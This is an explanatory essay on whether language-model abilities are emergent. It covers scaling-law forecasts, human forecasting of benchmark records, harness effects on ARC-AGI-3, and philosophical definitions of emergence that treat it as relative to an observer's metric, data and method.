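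The researchers fitted a law for loss to models with about 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with 268 million, a forecast distance of 8 times in parameters and about 64 times in compute. They tried more than 800 random combinations of settings at each of the four smallest sizes. When they used only four combinations per size, they saw no scaling law. With 16, the results were still too scattered for a reliable fit. A law appeared with 64 but extrapolated poorly, and the forecast was accurate only with 256. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training also cut the squared error of the forecast by 98%.

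Small models need more tuning because fewer settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A developer who tries four random combinations has a 72% chance of finding none this good at the smaller size and a 27% chance at the larger one.

Poor tuning tends to raise the measured loss most in the smallest models, which can make loss seem to fall faster with scale than it does. For example, say the best achievable losses at three sizes, each ten times the last, are 4.0, 3.6 and 3.24. A developer who tunes the smallest model badly and measures 4.2 will see a fall of 14% between the first two models instead of 10%, and will forecast 3.09 for the largest. The largest model will then seem to underperform even if it reaches 3.24.

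Even thorough tuning doesn't make a long forecast safe. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law several times to separate samples of 128 runs at each of the four smallest sizes. The fits agreed near the data but diverged further out, mainly because they gave very different estimates of the loss that no amount of scale removes. Two invented laws show how this happens, with n for the number of tenfold increases in size:

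L = 1.5 + 2.5 × 0.8ⁿ

L = 2.0 + 2.0 × 0.75ⁿ

Both scaling laws give a loss of 4.0 at the smallest model size and 3.5 at ten times that size. At a hundred times the smallest size, they differ by only 0.025, which would be hard to detect. But if an ability appears once the loss falls to 2.4, the second law predicts that the ability will require a model about ten times as large as the first law does.

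The researchers ran into this problem when they compared two language model designs, one that rescales the network's internal values before each main calculation and one that rescales them after. If they let each design have its own minimum loss, rescaling after seemed better at sizes beyond those they had tested. If they assumed the same minimum for both, rescaling before remained better. They recommend giving more weight to comparisons at sizes close to those tested and not relying on extrapolation alone.

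Their tuning is practical, because one run with a billion parameters takes about as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million. But they forecast only loss, and nobody has shown that better tuning would make any of the 28 irregular tasks regular. They assume that models trained on the same text will have similar abilities if they have the same loss, even when no one can predict what those abilities are. If this is right, a developer can use small models to choose the better design without being able to predict what the large model will do.

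### Predicting the next generation

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) report more success with an easier kind of forecast in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They collected results on six benchmarks for about 7,000 models, most of which had received further training after the initial run. They then estimated the score that only 2% of models with a given amount of training compute would exceed, rather than the score of any one model. They fitted an S-shaped curve to this boundary for one period and checked it against models from the next, using four periods, the last of which ended in March 2025.

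If the boundary is right, 98% of the new models should score at or below it. On four of the six benchmarks, the share was within two percentage points of 98%. The main exception was MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, where more than the expected 2% of new models scored above the boundary. The share on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, also deviated from 98%, but by less.

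This criterion barely penalises boundaries that are too high. A boundary set at a perfect score for every amount of compute would have 100% of models at or below it, so it would miss the target by only two points and pass. Zhang and colleagues therefore also use a measure that penalises boundaries for being too far from the scores, and the same four benchmarks were stable on it. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the S-shaped boundary missed its target share by 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a constant boundary that ignores compute, so knowing the compute helped, but a forecaster could do fairly well without it.

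The researchers also limited these tests to the range of compute that both periods covered, so they were forecasting later models rather than larger ones. Their result therefore doesn't show that anyone could have predicted an ability from smaller models. The upper boundary follows a more regular pattern than individual models' scores. Among models without further training, those with more compute often scored lower than those with less.

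The exception is more relevant to emergence. In a separate analysis of size and release date, Zhang and colleagues estimated the boundary for models with 13 billion parameters. On MATH Level 5, it rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15% to 52%. These are fitted values at the ends of the period, so they are approximate. Even so, models went from failing almost all of the hard mathematics problems to solving almost all of them, without any increase in parameters. A forecast based on the sizes of the early models would have failed badly, however smooth their scaling curve was.

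### Were the failed forecasts for sharp abilities?

None of these studies reports both sharpness and forecasting error for the same tasks, so they can't show whether the abilities forecasters got wrong were the sharp ones. The breakthrough category in Lourie, Hu and Cho's count comes closest, but it mixes the two properties. They count breakthrough curves as irregular because S-shaped curves are hard to extrapolate, but they don't measure how steep each curve is or test whether anyone could have forecast it.

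The other four kinds of irregular curve don't require a sharp rise. A score can decline slowly, wander or scatter widely and still be hard to forecast. Results on HellaSwag also suggest that a particular method can fail on a gradual curve. HellaSwag followed the same simple law for two training texts in the comparison by Lourie, Hu and Cho, yet in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* the S-shaped curves missed it by 4.0 points on average and the neural network by only 0.5. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* fitted the S-shaped curves to a single series of models, and the average includes runs from other families, on which these curves did much worse, so their error reflects the method more than the ability.

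The results for the Brier score are the best evidence that sharpness and unpredictability are separate. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues removed jumps in LaMDA's performance by switching from a multiple-choice grade to the Brier score. A year later, Schaeffer and a larger group found that the Brier score on individual questions correlated much less with compute than the probability of the correct answer did. Changing the metric can therefore smooth a curve without restoring most of its correlation with scale. This evidence is indirect, because the two papers studied different models and the second measured correlations instead of forecasting errors.

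There is less evidence for abilities that are sharp but well forecast. The closest examples are the forecasts by Snell and colleagues, who used fine-tuning, and by van Adrichem and colleagues, who used hints. Neither team forecast a rise known to be as steep as GPT-3's on addition.

Researchers could use the results Gadre and colleagues have published to test directly whether forecast errors are larger on the tasks with the sharpest curves, without training any new models. They would hold out the largest models and forecast their scores on all 46 tasks from the smaller ones.

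## Were human forecasters surprised, and by what?

Forecasters have often been surprised, and nearly all their largest errors came from underestimating how fast scores would rise. But they were predicting the best score that any AI system would reach by a certain date, which is different from predicting a scaling curve. Unlike the models on a scaling curve, the systems that set successive records may come from different developers and differ in their data, training method or harness (the software that connects a model to a test and controls what information the model receives and retains).

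A bad forecast by date therefore doesn't show that a scaling curve was sharp. Suppose a score rises by five points with each doubling of training compute. A forecaster who knows this but expects two doublings in the coming year, when there are six, will predict a score 20 points too low, although the scaling curve is a straight line. Forecasters may also not be surprised by a sharp scaling curve if they know roughly how large next year's models will be and where the rise begins.

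### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021, Steinhardt's research group started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Between 60 and 70 people predicted what the best scores on four tests would be on June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. One was MMLU and another was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the record was then 6.9%. The other two tested image and video recognition. The table shows the central forecasts for the first year.

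| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Error of forecast, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 too low |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 too low |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 too low |
| Recognition of images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 too high |

The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the ranges the forecasters had given a 90% probability. The forecasters had not expected the MATH record to pass 50% until 2025, and even that forecast had seemed surprisingly high to Steinhardt.

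Low effort and the platform's limits explain at most part of the forecasters' error. The forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the average prize was about $20 per question, and the platform limited how wide a range they could give. But Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, to predict the 2026 MATH record without that limit, and the score reached in 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of their forecast.

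The size of the error on MATH depends on the exact deadline. Google released the result for its Minerva model on June 30, 2022, the date the forecasts were for. Until then the record was about 7%, so if the deadline had been one day earlier, the same forecast would have been about six points too high. Besides scale, Minerva benefited from further training on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text and from a majority vote among its answers. The jump in the record is therefore weak evidence of how sharply mathematical ability rises with model size.

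Forecasters did better the following year. In July 2022, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. The records by then were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts and well within the range he had considered likely. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters underestimated MMLU again, with a July 2022 median of 72.5%, but the MATH result was within their range. Steinhardt acknowledged that two results are too few to show that anyone's probabilities were reliable.

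Steinhardt had also published his reasons, so he could check whether he had been right about what caused the improvement. The MATH record rose by about 19 points, and he guessed afterwards where 18 of them came from. He attributed 11 to a larger model with more training data and a better balance between the two, and eight to training on solutions written step by step. He subtracted one because the model was trained on less mathematical text than Minerva. If he is right, even a perfect scaling law would have failed to predict much of the year's progress.

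### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Some later forecasts of large gains were accurate. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared predictions for 2025 with the results. On FrontierMath, a collection of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The starting score was 2%, or 24% if OpenAI's o3 model is included. Measured from 2%, the gain was almost as large as the one on MATH that had greatly surprised forecasters in 2022. A large rise in the top score is therefore not always a surprise, although forecasters who knew about o3 only had to predict the last 17 points.

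On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, the same survey's median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, the median forecast was 60%. Epoch AI described that forecast as fairly close when the result appeared to be six points higher, but a later correction raised the result to 72.6%, which doubled the error.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting many kinds of events. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a survey from late 2025, in which respondents predicted the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years earlier than the median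 expert had predicted.

The gap looks smaller when counted in problems. According to a reader's comment on the institute's post, the hard section had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would get at least five of 15 right about 5% of the time. A lucky record is more likely than that, because the record is the best of many attempts by different models. The experts were probably too pessimistic, but 15 problems are too few to show by how much.

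The forecasters also disagreed widely. A quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030, nearly twice the median expert's forecast. The result after the survey would not have surprised them. In a September 2025 paper, the Forecasting Research Institute had already found that both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and a third test.

For its next report on timelines, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked all three groups the same questions about time horizons. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the difficulty of software tasks by how long they take a human expert. A model's 80% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the record 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours.

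| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Median year for reaching eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On May 8, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That passed the public's median forecast for the end of December and came close to the other two medians, with more than seven months left. The survey stayed open for another three days, so a few people may have answered after seeing the result. It is too early to say how far off the forecasts will be.

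The three groups nearly agreed about 2026 but differed by up to nine years on when the record would reach eight hours. The experts' median forecasts imply an abrupt slowdown, in which the record grows by a factor of 2.3 in about eight months, then takes three or four years to grow by nearly the same factor again. Medians from two questions may not reflect any one person's view, and there may be good reasons to expect slower progress. Still, if the recent pace continues, a steady trend without any jump in ability will surprise the experts, and it will surprise the public much more.

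In mid-January, a forecaster writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) predicted the 50% time horizon for 2026, and by early March her figure already seemed clearly too low. She had also predicted that AI systems wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal. After a series of AI proofs, she thought this forecast had failed too, but when she checked, she found the result more ambiguous.

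### A steady index and a test that jumped

In 2026, progress on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out, looked very different from progress on a broad index. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that humans could solve all of the games, while the top AI score in March was about 0.5%. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% on the same standard harness. ARC Prize called Astra a "noticeable step-function change" in what frontier models can do.

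Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number, showed no such jump. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5, released in August 2025, to 167 for Astra in September 2026. This rate of about 16 points a year is close to the 14 points a year that Epoch had measured since September 2024.

This resembles Ganguli and colleagues' account, in which the total is predictable but individual parts can change abruptly. Suppose that the ARC-AGI-3 score follows an S-shaped curve as general capability increases, as several tasks did in Ruan and colleagues' study, and that capability grows steadily. A rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months then implies that the climb from 10% to 90% takes between four and five months. The score can therefore rise this quickly without a sudden change in general capability. But a forecaster in March couldn't have predicted from the steady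 index alone when the climb would begin, because a score of 0.5% gives little indication of where the middle of the curve lies.

The resemblance is limited because Ganguli and colleagues were describing loss in models of increasing scale, whereas the index follows the best model from any developer over time. OpenAI's own models come closer to a series. On the standard harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, much like the last three scores in GPT-3's addition curve (0.9%, 8.4% and 80.4%). But the scores for the three newer models come without figures for parameters or training compute, and OpenAI may have changed much more than scale between them, so we can't place them on a scaling curve or tell how sharp the rise was per doubling of compute.

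The choice of test also affects how sudden progress looks. ARC Prize looks for tasks that people can manage and AI systems can't, so scores on its tests start very low by design. If developers then make fast progress, the scores will seem to jump from nothing. Once results are in, it is also easy to find a test whose scores jumped. To find out how often individual scores jump while the overall score rises steadily, someone would have to choose a list of tests in advance and count the jumps.

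METR's time-horizon measure rose faster than forecasters expected, even though it combines results from many software tasks rather than tracking a single one. An index's growth rate can be easy to measure afterwards even if few people expected that rate to continue.

Whether Astra's score was surprising is a separate question from whether it rose quickly. The best evidence of surprise comes from ARC Prize's expectations about efficiency. Before launch, it thought an AI system that solved a game might still need many more actions than a person. But with a harness suited to OpenAI's models, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize concedes that it had expected efficiency to continue to separate AI systems from people, but it gave no date or number.

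It now describes frontier models' behaviour as more "binary-like", meaning that once a model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The average score could therefore rise quickly if a new model works out many games that its predecessors didn't. The score depends on efficiency as well as completion, so a model that solves games slowly scores lower than it would on a simple count of solved games.

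The harness can change the result as much as the model does. ARC Prize's standard harness keeps only the notes that a model chooses to carry forward, while its Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and compresses long histories. Astra's best score with the Provider Adapter was 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared this with Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness, a comparison that greatly exaggerates the improvement. Even on the standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the reasoning effort testers selected. More effort didn't always help, since the "none" setting scored 35.2%, twice the score of "low".

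OpenAI had noticed the effect of the harness before Astra's release. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning and summarised long histories instead of deleting the oldest parts. OpenAI ran this comparison itself and has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's results for Astra show an effect in the same direction. Some of the models that scored below 1% in March may therefore have been better at learning unfamiliar games than their scores with the standard harness indicated.

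## Is emergence relative to the observer?

Emergence is partly relative to the observer. Two researchers can study the same models, disagree about whether an ability is emergent, and both be right, because they chose different metrics or forecast from different data. In other cases, one of them has made a mistake. Some facts about the models also do not depend on the observer.

### The argument for relativity

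The argument that emergence is relative has four steps:

1. How sharply a score rises depends on the metric, the axis and the model sizes tested.
2. Whether a forecast succeeds depends on the forecaster's data and method.
3. An ability is emergent if its score rises sharply and nobody could have forecast the rise.
4. The verdict on an ability can therefore change while the models stay the same.

The conclusion is true, but some steps in the argument are weaker than others. The claim about sharpness is right about metrics and axes. For example, Schaeffer and colleagues scored the same GPT-3 answers in two ways and got a jump from one and a smooth curve from the other. The claim is misleading about model sizes, because training models of more sizes only reveals more of a curve that was already there. Breakthroughness does change when developers add sizes, but that is a weakness of the formula.

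Whether a rise in performance can be forecast does depend on the observer. By fine-tuning copies of a small model that all scored at chance, Snell and colleagues could forecast where the rise would begin. Someone with only those scores could not have done so, because they showed no trend to extrapolate.

The definition in step 3 is open to dispute. Wei and colleagues' definition doesn't mention forecasting, so someone who accepts it, but not the inference they draw from it, can agree that emergence is relative to the metric without agreeing that it is also relative to the forecaster.

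Emergence also depends on more than the observer. The same eight GPT-3 models improved smoothly on the general-knowledge questions of TriviaQA but abruptly on three-digit addition. Both tests score each answer as right or wrong, so the difference between the curves must come from the models and the tasks.

### Why a verdict changes

A verdict on emergence can change because someone answers the original question better or because someone asks a new one, but only a better answer shows that the original verdict was wrong. Suppose a chemist reports that a powder doesn't dissolve in water. The report is wrong if the powder dissolves in water after longer stirring, but dissolving it in alcohol wouldn't contradict the report.

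| What changes | Example | What happens to the old verdict |
|---|---|---|
| More model sizes | Training models between 13 and 175 billion parameters | It may turn out to be wrong |
| More test questions | Finding that a score of 0% was really 0.005% | It may turn out to be wrong |
| Different metric | Edit distance instead of exact match | It still holds for the old metric |
| Different axis | Training compute instead of parameters | It still holds for the old axis |
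| Different forecasting method or data | Fine-tuning small models before testing them | It still holds for the old method and data |

Extra training runs can overturn a claim about models of a given size in general, though they can't change what one particular model scored.

The last three rows assume that the old verdict included its conditions. "A straight line through these scores doesn't predict the rise" remains true whatever methods people invent later, but "nobody can predict the rise" covers every method, so a single good forecast refutes it. Similarly, "the model suddenly learned to add" sounds like a claim about any reasonable measure of addition, so a smooth curve on one of them counts against it. People who leave out the conditions are making a stronger claim, perhaps without realising it.

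### Older versions of the idea

Philosophers debated a similar question long before language models existed. Some held that the transparency of water was emergent because nobody could have predicted it from the properties of hydrogen and oxygen. In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), Hempel and Oppenheim replied that such a claim means little until someone specifies the parts, which of their properties we may use, and which theory is available. A characteristic is emergent relative to these choices if the theory doesn't let us deduce it from the specified properties.

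Their examples show why all three are needed. We can add up the volumes of the bricks to get the volume of a wall, but adding up the volumes of its molecules doesn't work. The permitted properties must exclude any that already contain the answer, such as hydrogen's property of forming a transparent liquid with oxygen. Sarcolactic acid in solution rotates polarised light, and chemists can predict this from the arrangement of its atoms only if their theory includes a law connecting such arrangements with the effect.

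Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that emergence reflects how much we know at a given time and is "not an ontological trait inherent in some phenomena". A phenomenon that is emergent today may therefore not be emergent tomorrow. They also rejected the idea that nobody can predict a thing before it first appears. In 1871, Mendeleev used patterns among the known elements to predict germanium and several of its properties, fifteen years before its discovery. By the same reasoning, an ability might be predictable before any model has shown it.

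In a footnote, Hempel and Oppenheim discuss a definition by Henle that suits scaling curves better, because it doesn't mention parts. Henle calls a phenomenon emergent if nobody could have predicted it from the theories accepted at the time and the data available beforehand. The prediction has to come from the simplest hypothesis that the data and theories support, and Hempel and Oppenheim object that nobody has a satisfactory definition of simplicity. The same problem affects Wei and colleagues' claim that one cannot predict emergent abilities by "simply extrapolating". Extending a straight line is presumably simple, but it's less clear whether extending a power law fitted to the logarithms of the scores is too.

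*Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* (Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, 1999) went further and made the observer's surprise part of a test. Researchers in artificial life build simulated creatures and simple robots. In the test, the observer knows the rules for the individual parts and describes the behaviour of the whole in different terms. The behaviour counts as emergent if its link to the rules isn't obvious, so that it surprises the observer.

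Simulated birds that flock by following three steering rules clearly passed this test in 1987. Ronald and colleagues suggest that the birds might fail it now, because the technique has become common in computer graphics. A robot that follows walls fails, since anyone who knows that it seeks walls and avoids obstacles can work out what it will do. People are easily surprised, so Ronald and Sipper (2001) care more about how hard it is to explain the surprise away. Bonabeau and Dessalles (1997), in *Detection and emergence*, had already defined emergence in terms of detection, which made the observer's role explicit.

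Surprise is a less stable standard than deducibility. Two people with the same theory and data should agree about what follows from them, but one may be more surprised than the other. Hempel and Oppenheim set aside the psychological sense of "unexpected". Defining unpredictability as the failure of a stated method is closer to their view, because the size of a forecasting error doesn't depend on whether anyone is surprised by it.

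### Critics who look inside the network

Berti and colleagues observe that the competing definitions differ less on what emergence is than on where to look for it. Some critics think researchers should look inside the network, and that curves and forecasts are a distraction.

The philosopher Vladimír Havlík argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that the usual definition gives the false impression that only unpredictable abilities are emergent. He asks us to imagine that we used only large models, in which every ability occurred easily. We wouldn't know how small models performed, so we couldn't define any ability as emergent in relation to scale. Yet the abilities would still have arisen and would still have causes. Havlík considers a network's abilities emergent, regardless of how steeply performance rises with scale, because they come from the interactions of many neurons and nobody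 can deduce them from the behaviour of each neuron.

His thought experiment affects sharpness and unpredictability differently. A laboratory that never trained small models wouldn't know its scaling curve, but there would still be a fact about how those models would have scored, just as a bridge has a breaking load even if nobody has tested it. So the ability could still be sharp. But its predictability depends on the laboratory, which would have no smaller models to forecast from. This is a good reason not to treat a forecaster's ignorance as a property of the model.

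Havlík's alternative, though, would count every ability that comes from many neurons as emergent, including GPT-3's general knowledge, which improved smoothly. The word would then no longer help a safety tester distinguish abilities that appear without warning from the rest. His account may also depend on the observer more than he intends, because it has the form that Hempel and Oppenheim analysed. The neurons are the parts, and what we can deduce from them depends on the theory we have.

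Havlík's best reply uses an idea from the philosopher Mark Bedau, who calls a system's behaviour weakly emergent if it can be derived only by simulating the system. That would be a fact about the system and wouldn't depend on what observers know. Havlík offers this only as a hypothesis about neural networks, and it can't apply to all of their properties, because OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from much smaller models.

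Krakauer and colleagues have a stricter standard for emergence than Havlík. They require a compact description of what happens inside the network, and they don't accept an abrupt rise in performance or a surprising result as evidence of one. They point out that a computer program may do nothing useful until someone adds the last piece of code, but the sudden improvement isn't emergent. Flocking does count as emergent for them, even though it is now familiar, because a few facts about the flock can stand in for the details of every bird. Their argument is a fair objection to anyone who treats a jump on a benchmark as proof that the network has reorganised itself. A developer may still need to know how steep the curve is and whether anyone could have forecast it, and their standard doesn't cover either. It also still depends partly on an observer, since someone has to decide which behaviour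 the compact description should predict, and how accurately.

### What stays the same for every observer

Once researchers have fixed the task, the metric and the training method, each model size has an average score over all the runs the method could produce. The curve through these averages is the same for everyone, so a researcher can be wrong about it, even when we know it poorly, as with GPT-3.

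The variation between runs is also a fact about the models, and it limits what a forecaster can do. Let S be the score of a single run and f a forecast based only on scale. Then

average of (S − f)² = variance of S + (average of S − f)².

The variance is the average squared distance between a run's score and the mean. A forecaster can reduce the last term to zero by predicting the mean, but the variance remains.

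This limit applies to forecasts from scale alone. Someone who can watch the training run may do better, as Howe (2026) found in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* with 30 small models that differed only in their seeds. The models took between 5,650 and 7,400 training steps to acquire induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. A forecast from the training settings gives the same time for every run, so even a forecast at the midpoint of that range would be 875 steps off for the earliest and latest runs.

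Howe waited instead for a component that induction builds on, an attention head that attends to the previous token. Howe forecast that induction would appear 975 steps after this head did. Intervals about 300 steps wide contained the true time in all 15 held-out runs. The training loss ranked the runs equally well but typically gave only 50 steps' warning. The study is a single-author preprint on two-layer models, and it concerns training time instead of model size. Still, it shows how variation that looks random to one forecaster can be predictable to another who has more data.

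In principle, the result of training could be predicted from the random seed, but this is hard to do without running the training. Havlík cites a finding that changing one starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can have the same effect as choosing new values for all the starting weights.

A forecaster's computing power therefore matters as much as the data. Anyone with enough of it can train the large model and measure its score, so with unlimited computing power almost nothing would be unpredictable. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) applies this idea to information in general. In one experiment, language models had to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 rounds of a simple rule. The models quickly learned to predict one rule's results as well as possible, improved slowly on another's, and made no progress on a third's. All three rules are deterministic, so anyone who applies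 them step by step gets the right answer. The third rule's results look random only to an observer who can't do enough computation.

### A definition that names its conditions

The definitions can include these conditions. For a given model family, task and metric, let s(N) be the average score at scale N.

The ability is **sharp**, relative to a unit of scale, a range and a threshold g, if somewhere in that range

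s(2N) − s(N) ≥ g.

It is **unpredictable**, relative to a target scale T, data D, a group of methods M and a tolerance e, if every method f in M gives

|f(D) − s(T)| > e.

The data must not include results from the target model, for the same reason that the properties of hydrogen must not include the fact that it forms water. The methods must use much less compute than training the target model, and they must be fixed before anyone sees the result. An ability is emergent in the strong sense relative to these conditions if it is both sharp and unpredictable.

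For GPT-3's three-digit addition, the family is the eight GPT-3 models, and the metric is exact match with fifty solved examples. The single run at each size has to substitute for the average. The score rises 72 points between the two largest models, which are at most four doublings apart in size. If the score never falls as models grow, it must rise by at least 18 points in one of those doublings. Addition is therefore sharp if the threshold is 15 points per doubling, but the published scores don't show whether it is sharp at a threshold of 25, because an even rise would stay below 25 points per doubling, while an uneven one might reach it.

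The table applies the definition of unpredictability, with a tolerance of ten points, to the 175-billion-parameter model, which scored 80.4%. The forecasts are retrospective, calculated from the scores Brown and colleagues published.

| Scores used | Method | Forecast | Within tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with 125 million and 6.7 billion parameters | Straight line through the scores | 1.5% | No |
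| The same two models | Power law through minus the logarithm of the scores | 2.7% | No |
| All seven smaller models | Power law fitted to minus the logarithm of the scores | 10% | No |
| Models with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters | Power law through minus the logarithm of the scores | 82% | Yes |

The last forecast is off by less than two points, but this doesn't show that addition was predictable. A power law of this kind fits any two scores exactly, so the fit didn't indicate whether the law would continue to hold. A forecaster in 2020 might have guessed that the curve had bent at 6.7 billion parameters and ignored the smaller models, but could equally have dismissed the 13-billion-parameter model as an outlier. The forecast also depends on that model, in which the rise had already begun.

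Addition was therefore emergent in the strong sense relative to a threshold of 15 points, the models up to 6.7 billion parameters, and the two simple curves in the table as prediction methods. If the 13-billion-parameter model is included, the answer depends on whether the prediction methods also include a curve through the last two scores, and nobody registered a set of methods in advance.

### Is a relative property arbitrary?

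Whether an ability counts as emergent depends on many conditions, but this doesn't let people get whatever answer they want. A chemist can choose a solvent but not whether a powder dissolves in it. Similarly, a forecaster can choose a method, but whether it works depends on the models.

Howe's rule is an example. Its delay of 975 steps held up well with a wider model and sparser repetition, and again with a different artificial language. But when Howe halved the learning rate, the delay became 2.27 times as long. In another artificial language, looking at the previous token was useful in itself, so the early component formed even where induction couldn't, and the rule gave a false alarm in all ten of those runs. The forecaster couldn't have made the original rule work there by making different choices.

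Relative claims of unpredictability also differ in strength. A claim is stronger when it covers more forecasting methods. If no method in a large group can forecast a score, no method in a subset of that group can either. A claim is also stronger when forecasters have more data, provided they can ignore what they don't need. An ability that no published method can forecast, even with data from every model up to half the target's size, is unpredictable in a much stronger sense than one that a straight line through three scores fails to predict.

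Abrahão and Zenil (2021), in *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers*, prove that an observer's influence can have definite limits. They study deterministic systems that a computer can simulate, and they measure emergence by the amount of new information that the observer can't derive. The result depends on the observer's formal theory, but not on the programming language, errors in observation or which of the permitted measures the observer uses. In some systems, new information grows so fast that their behaviour eventually becomes emergent for every theory. The proof doesn't carry over directly to language models, because the measures it permits agree up to a fixed constant, whereas exact match and edit distance can give curves with quite different shapes.

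The choice of conditions becomes arbitrary if someone makes it after seeing the results. With dozens of metrics available, a researcher can probably find one that shows a jump or one that shows a smooth curve, whichever they want. Ronald and colleagues suggest that anyone who thinks of emergence as a departure from what the observer expected should write down those expectations before running the experiment.
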